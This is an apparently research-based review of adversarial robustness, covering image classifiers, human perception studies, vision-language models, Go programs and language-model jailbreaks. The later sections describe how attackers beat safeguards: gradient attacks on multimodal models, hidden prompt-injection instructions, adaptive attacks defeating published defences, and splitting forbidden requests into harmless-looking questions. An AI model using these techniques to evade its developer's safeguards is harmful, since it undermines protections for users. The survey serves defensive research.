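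| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Budget used by Yang and colleagues | Smaller distance divided by the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

A handful of duplicated or very noisy training images were excluded from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The MNIST distances are more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.3 that Mądry's group used.

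A classifier can avoid all mistakes, with or without an attack, if images of different classes are more than twice as far apart as an attacker can move an image. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier picks the class that contains the image nearest to its input. If an attacker moves a picture of a cat by less than r, the altered picture is still less than r from a cat and more than r from every image of another class, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that the data do not force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and that the trade-off results from current training methods.

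The proof assumes access to every image a class can contain, but the measurements cover only the images in each dataset. Uncollected images from different classes may lie closer together. Yang and colleagues reply that such close pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those test sets should be possible. That is a fair inference that a suitable classifier exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

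Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this outcome. They wrote that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for some dataset, existing networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile features and will lose that part when robust training removes them. The two positions are therefore compatible for existing networks, but differ on whether the loss is permanent. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that part of the loss is not permanent. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, and adding dropout to two of the training methods narrowed that gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

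### The measured loss of accuracy

Among 18 ImageNet networks, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy? (2018)* found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. In the fitted formula, the ℓ∞ size of the change needed to fool a network is

0.01 × (4.3 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5)

which gives 0.046 for a network with 60% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. This is a correlation between networks of different designs, so it doesn't tell a developer how much accuracy a particular defence will take away.

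*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, addresses that question more directly by comparing the clean accuracy of all 186 robust networks on four RobustBench leaderboards with that of normally trained networks. The second-to-last column uses only the 90 networks for which the study found a published accuracy for exactly the same design.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary network | Points behind the same design with ordinary training | Ten most robust networks: points behind the best ordinary one |
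|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8 brightness steps | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8 brightness steps | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4 brightness steps | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

No robust network matched the best ordinary one on any of the four leaderboards. That gap also reflects differences in design and training data, so comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same design gives a better estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training. The average loss in that comparison is 4 to 14 points.

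Even this estimate is rough, because the accuracies of the ordinary networks come from published papers and collections of trained models rather than new training runs under equal conditions. The CIFAR-100 average also uses only ten exact matches. Some robust networks were trained on more images than their ordinary counterparts, which may make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is.

When accuracy is high, a large increase in errors can look small in percentage points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ norm misclassify 6.35% of unaltered images on average, while the best ordinary network misclassifies 0.5%. A user who is never attacked would therefore see, on average, about thirteen times as many mistakes with one of these robust networks.

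The loss of accuracy has been shrinking, though unevenly. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 were on average 25 points behind the best ordinary network of that time, and those published in 2024 were about 14 points behind. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 6 points in 2018, 15 in 2020 and 8 in 2024. These averages depend on which networks people submitted, and the later networks often had better designs or more data as well as better robust training. The averages give some support to the view that better methods can reduce the loss, but the average gap did not close in any of these years.

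## Whether human vision shows that robustness is possible

People seem to be both accurate and robust. They recognise photographs reliably, and the changes that make a network call a bus an ostrich do not mislead them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that researchers expected machine object recognition to be possible before anyone had achieved it, because the brain can recognise objects, and that a brain that resisted adversarial examples would likewise show that robustness is possible. Carlini and colleagues call the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large", and *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020) describes biological systems as "naturally robust".

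The argument depends on two premises. The first is that people are robust in the sense used to test networks, meaning that for most images, no change within the allowed limit would alter a person's answer. The second is that a network can learn to do what the brain does.

Most of the evidence for human robustness comes from images made to fool networks. Showing such an image to a person is a transfer attack, and transfer attacks usually make a system look more robust than it is, even when the images were designed to fool a separately trained copy of the same network. A brain has much less in common with a network than such a copy does, so transfer attacks on people are probably weaker still.

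### Very short exposures

To make the changes as likely as possible to transfer to people, Elsayed and colleagues optimised each one against ten ImageNet networks at once. They first added a layer to each network that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They then asked 38 people to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns. The changes were as large as 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice them, but generally gave the same answers when they had unlimited time.

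Changes of that size might cause mistakes simply by degrading the picture, so the researchers used two controls. In one, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its size and texture but almost always left networks' answers unchanged. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which reports the experiment again, estimates that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points. In the other control, the picture belonged to neither of the classes on offer. For example, people had to label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog after an attack had altered it towards "dog". People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than hide the original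 object.

Fifty other people did the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. They got 13.5% of the attacked pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the effect in the timed experiment may have come from perturbations covering important parts of the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with enough time usually resist these attacks. The brain has many feedback connections, which need time to act and may make people more robust. Alternatively, people may be just as vulnerable to other changes, which attacks on networks without feedback cannot find. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

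### Small biases with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then used changes of 2 to 16 brightness steps and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In one of three such experiments, both versions came from a picture of something else, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. On average, people chose the version the attack favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance.

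The bias was smallest for the smallest changes, of 2 brightness steps. People followed the perturbation on 52% of these trials, while a network the attack had not been designed for followed it on 85.3%. People also made few errors when classifying a single altered image, even with changes of 16 steps. Adversarial perturbations therefore carry some information that people can use, but this experiment does not show that they make people misclassify photographs.

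Earlier studies disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a machine would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. The agreement dropped to near chance when they controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Such guesses are less likely to explain the paired comparisons, in which both versions showed the same object.

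### Images made against robust networks

Attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked 119 people to sort pictures into nine animal categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. They made the pictures by attacking either an ordinary ResNet-50 or one of three adversarially trained versions.

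With an ℓ2 budget of 30, images made against the most effective robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Images made against the ordinary network had almost no effect. In targeted attacks, people chose the target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Results were similar for exposures of 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the errors did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

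However, the budget was large. A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every value by about 20 brightness steps, while the usual ImageNet test allows 4. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, cite work by Tramèr and others showing that images can lose their original meaning at ℓ2 budgets above 19, because an attacker can paste in another object. Some of Gaziv's pictures may therefore show the target animal, and people who reported seeing it in those pictures would not be mistaken. But people chose the target more than 10% of the time from a much smaller budget of about 9, compared with 6.1 for a change of 4 brightness steps to every value.

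It took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as to disrupt a separately trained robust network by the same amount. This comparison probably overstates people's relative robustness, because the second network had the same design as the network the changes were designed to fool. Gaziv and colleagues treat their results as a lower limit on human sensitivity, since changes designed with a better model of the brain might be more disruptive.

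### Neurons in a monkey

Guo and colleagues came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. For each site, with response r(x) to image x, they measured

E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary images. Dividing by σ allows a comparison between brain cells and the units of a network. The experiment ran as follows:

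1. Fit an adversarially trained network to predict the responses of the 21 sites.
2. Run PGD on this model to find the changes that should alter each site's response most.
3. Show the monkey the original and altered images for 100 milliseconds each and record the responses.
4. Refit the model to the new recordings and repeat the next day, for six days in all.

With the smallest changes, of ℓ2 length 1, the attacks had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second. Turning one pixel from black to white is a larger change, with a length of 1.73. People could tell the originals from images altered by a length of 1 only 51% of the time. With a change of length 10, the attack could make a site respond more strongly to an image from its least preferred category than it normally did to images from its most preferred category.

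The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The gap between the sites and the robust networks may be larger than measured, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks directly but could attack the brain only through an imperfect model. They suggest that either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects errors at a later stage or by combining the responses of many neurons. Recordings from single sites cannot show which is true, because an animal does not recognise an object from one site's response.

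### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how well people classify adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the best network misclassified. AutoAttack had made their record-setting network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified these altered images, and the three people then classified the originals.

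The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling the study's scaling laws predict for networks.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an altered image valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, which no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

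| | All 10,000 attacked images | 9,273 images after removing invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated average | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference in percentage points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

If an attack turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of another animal, the image is invalid, but the benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct. A network that classified every image as people do would therefore score about 90%, and scoring 100% would require answers that people consider wrong. The network's shortfall from 100% thus overstates its gap to human performance. Yet that gap is about 17 points with or without the invalid images, so most of the network's errors are still real.

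These figures are rough. The raters were few and belonged to the research team, and they got more than a tenth of the unaltered originals wrong, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. AutoAttack also makes different images for each network, so the 727 invalid images are not a fixed set that applies to every network. And as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the human score measures whether people could still see the right class in images made to fool a network, not how well they would do against an attack aimed at them.

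The invalid images also weaken the claim that CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist. Yang and colleagues measured distances between real photographs, but some images altered within the usual perturbation limit look to people like another class, even though no photograph of that class is that close to the original.

### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

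People and robust networks share some errors, which might suggest that adversarial training teaches networks to categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this in 2026 with four robust ImageNet networks. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two of the networks confidently labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, giving ten judgements for each of the 1,008 pictures.

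The four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these judgements, which is about chance. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures that all ten people classified the same way, the networks did no better than chance.

The networks' average agreement with people had to be close to 50%, because exactly one of the two networks compared on each picture agrees with any given person. The result is informative because none of the four networks did better than the rest. In a simulation, a network that categorised pictures as people do agreed with them more than 85% of the time, even on pictures chosen to make it disagree with another network.

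A comparison with 17 other robust networks avoids this problem, because Reznik and colleagues had not used them to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust networks showed no sign of agreeing with people more often.

These pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the results do not contradict the networks' robustness scores. Adversarial training controls where the boundaries between classes lie only near the training images. A network can therefore become more robust within a budget without categorising more like a person.

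### What the human example can establish

People correctly classify many images that reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Those images must still contain enough information to identify the object, so a classifier can resist these changes. This refutes the strongest impossibility claim, that any accurate classifier must fail on the changes that fool today's networks. Other small changes, designed for a particular person, might still fool that person.

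Tests with random noise cannot settle the matter either. As Veerabadran and colleagues note, the argument that Ford and colleagues made about errors under noise applies to people as well as machines. Suppose we add random noise with an ℓ2 length of about 30, which people generally tolerate, to many copies of one photograph, and a person misreads 1% of them. If that person always gives the same answer to the same image, at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.18 of an image the person would misread. People may make far fewer errors on a clear photograph, but no experiment could include enough trials to show that the rate is low enough to allow a much larger distance.

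A full test would need a white-box attack on a person. To compute the gradient that PGD needs, researchers would need a complete working model of that person's visual system. An attack without gradients, such as Square Attack, would need thousands of answers about each image, and a person would get tired, answer inconsistently and remember the original picture. Researchers could instead fit a network to one person's responses and attack that network, much as Guo and colleagues did with the monkey. If the resulting images fooled the person, that would show the person was vulnerable, but if they failed, it might mean only that the model was poor.

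Even if human vision is robust, a network may not be able to learn the same robustness from labelled photographs. People learn from a rich, changing, three-dimensional world and use their vision for many tasks. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which more data, training on several tasks, representations of depth and feedback connections each made networks more robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that random responses like those of biological neurons also help, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. These findings suggest ways to design more robust networks, but human vision does not show how much data or computation a robust network would need.

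People may also be robust partly because they cannot perceive fragile patterns that predict the label. This does little harm when they recognise everyday objects, but Buckner suggests that networks may be better than people at predicting how proteins fold because they use features that people cannot perceive. For such tasks, human vision provides no example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

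## Whether larger models have changed the answer

Since the 2010s, developers have built models that describe photographs, beat the best human players at Go and answer questions on almost any subject. If robustness came with general ability, larger models would resist adversarial examples without any special defence.

A low attack success rate is often mistaken for security against a determined attacker. The rate is the share of cases in which a particular attack succeeds with a particular amount of effort. A model is secure against a determined attacker if attacks still fail when the attacker studies the defence, changes methods and keeps trying. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak, as happened with the image defences that were later broken.

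### Larger image classifiers

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They overlaid geometric patterns, added noise and other damage, and used artistic versions of the objects, with no limit on the size of the change. The average attack success rate, in per cent, roughly followed the formula

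55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

which gives 36% for the smallest dataset and 23% for the largest. Part of this fall belongs to model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. A tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 percentage points. But the attacks did not search for the change that would do each model the most harm, so these figures measure how well models cope with strange pictures and say little about security.

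Size has helped against worst-case changes within a small budget when developers combined it with adversarial training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network with about a billion weights on some five billion examples. The network classified 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4 brightness steps, it classified 71% correctly, more than ten points above earlier work. AutoAttack has white-box access, so this result is relevant to security, though the attack still reversed about 15% of the correct answers.

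### Language models that take images

A vision-language model usually passes a picture through a vision encoder, often CLIP. A connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model then writes an answer. Every step is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can run PGD much as on a classifier. For a picture x, a question p and a correct answer made of the words y₁, y₂ and so on, the attacker looks for

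max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x + δ, p)

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, did this to LLaVA-1.5, a model with about seven billion weights. They used 500 pictures from each of six datasets and limited the change to each pixel to 8 brightness steps. Their strongest attack ran Auto-PGD against several correct answers, then tried again with more precise arithmetic on the pictures where the first attempt had failed. The caption scores in the table measure agreement with captions written by people, and can exceed 100.

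| Version of LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions right, unaltered | Questions right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary CLIP, with the rest of the model adversarially trained | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |
| CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder adversarially pre-trained on web images and text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
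| The same encoder, with the rest adversarially trained too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Under attack, the ordinary model answered no questions correctly. Attacks meant to produce a particular false caption succeeded nearly every time, even with a budget of 4 steps. Adversarial training of the language model could not make up for a fragile encoder, and it greatly reduced the model's ordinary performance. The large gains came from an encoder trained on adversarial examples throughout. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach and reported robustness gains over earlier models of about 30% on captions and 20% on questions. The defence that works here is therefore the one Mądry's group proposed in 2017, applied on a much larger scale. Even the best version in the table loses more than half its caption score and about two-fifths of its correct answers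 under attack.

Malik and colleagues also added random noise to each picture before passing it to the ordinary model. This raised the model's scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged gradients over noisy copies. But they acknowledge that the noise does not protect against a fully adaptive white-box attacker. As with several of the randomised defences of 2018, it makes attacks succeed less often but does not make the model secure.

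Attackers of commercial models have no access to gradients, so they have to rely on transfer. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 pictures to make three commercial models describe a different scene chosen by the attacker. None of the three was its developer's newest model by then. An automatic judge scored, from 0 to 1, how similar each model's description of the altered picture was to its description of the target scene. A score of 0.3 was enough to count as success.

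| Budget in brightness steps | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 | 82% | 46% | at most 5% |
| 16 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16, with a score of 0.7 required | 45% | 40% | 11% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of threshold, though human raters agreed with the judge's verdict at 0.3 in 93.7% of the cases they checked. The low figures at 4 steps are encouraging but weak evidence of security. Two earlier attacks had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 9% and 20% of pictures at 16 steps, so the model would have looked fairly safe until somebody tried a better attack. Making a model describe a chosen scene is also harder than making it describe the picture wrongly.

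### Superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo, mainly by getting the program to build a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe until the stones can no longer be saved. KataGo was vulnerable even though robustness ought to be easier to achieve in Go, where the best programs play far better than people, the attacker can make only legal moves, and robustness need not reduce ordinary skill.

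In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. For each one, they trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of the defended program. The adversaries could run its network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Visits" measures how far the defended program searches before each move, and KataGo needs about 64 for superhuman play.

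| Defence | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice games from hand-made ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developers had introduced the practice positions themselves, and the program stopped losing to the original adversary. The adversary that won 91% of games learned a new trick, in which KataGo gives up two stones and gains nothing in return. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The other adversaries in the table used new variants of the ring. People find these variants about equally easy to answer, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one to the next.

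The nine-round defence shows most clearly that learning to beat known attacks does not stop an attacker who can train a new one. In each round the program learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program, then won 81% of games. When the program searched more, at 4,096 visits, that adversary won only 4%, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

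These win rates measure security, because each adversary trained against the finished defence. They date from 2024 and don't show how later programs would perform. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computation as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that enough skill brings robustness by itself.

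### Language models and the missing definition

With images and Go, researchers at least agree on what counts as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacking and defending language models has lost this advantage. Their main example is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its developer has forbidden.

A program can check whether an image has the wrong label, but harm has no formal definition. Early studies searched a model's answers for set phrases. Later ones usually used another language model to classify answers as harmful or not, so what counts as harmful depends on that model.

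There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may write. The limit on changes to an image keeps its correct label the same, but a forbidden answer is wrong whatever the input. Some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. Adversarial training and certificates both need a stated set of changes to cover, and without one, developers mostly train against attacks they already know. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks, because a model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.

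Text is discrete, which makes the worst-case input hard to find. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, so gradients are a poor guide. People still find better attacks than automated searches do. A failed automated search is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness in a language model than a failed PGD attack is in an image classifier.

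Judging whether an attack succeeded is unreliable too. Many automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool the judges. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge may score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses. People without expert knowledge struggle to say whether dangerous instructions would work. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so other researchers often can't repeat a test.

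The argument applies less fully to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the model reads. Researchers can often check directly whether the model carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending an email. But the attacker's inputs are still unlimited. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with success rates above 90%.

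Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain content, not give the right answer in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. They recommend that scientific work on the problem focus on narrow versions with precise rules, like those the norm ball provided for images.

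### More reasoning, larger models and more safeguards

The best evidence for optimism comes from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. On many such tasks, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models spent longer reasoning, without any adversarial training for those tasks. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas adversarial training usually reduces it.

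Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. When attackers sought help with misuse, they often found wordings that the model could answer without clearly breaking the policy, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. The results are self-reported and measure how often attacks succeeded at stated levels of attacker effort, which in one test meant at most 25 attempts. Zaremba and colleagues do not present reasoning as a complete solution.

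Later work found further limits. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning consistently made models less robust when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain more. On this account, reasoning supplements adversarial training but does not replace it. In the paper's experiments with white-box attacks on images, less robust models also benefited when the attack budget was smaller. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's tests at 16 brightness steps, one version of the attack succeeded on 64% of pictures against Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning and 60% with it, a difference well within the margin of error for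 100 pictures.

The evidence on whether larger language models are more robust is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 study by Howe and others, which found larger models "modestly more robust on most tasks, though the effect is not reliable". They also cite a study in which models trained with more computation did worse on jailbreak tests. Zimmerli and colleagues describe earlier work in which extra computation helped attackers more than defenders at any fixed model size, although larger models made better use of defensive training. If that pattern continues, increasing model size could eventually favour defenders.

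Carlini's *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* gave another reason for hope, which is that text has far fewer dimensions than images. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, while a full-size ImageNet photograph has more than 10¹⁴³⁰⁰⁰ possible versions within the usual budget of 4 brightness steps. However, Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and doubted that anyone could do this for a language model. The smaller space also helps only if the model accepts only text. Malik and colleagues drew toxic answers from LLaVA by combining harmful requests with altered pictures, although robust encoders substantially reduced the problem without any training against jailbreaks.

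Developers also surround their models with filters and other safeguards, which Rando and colleagues say have clearly helped to protect users. If two filters each stop nine attacks in ten, independently of each other, only one attack in a hundred gets through. That is a real improvement against casual misuse, but an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns how the filters work can do better. Rando and colleagues worry that the complexity and secrecy of such systems keep outside researchers from finding out how often informed attackers would succeed.
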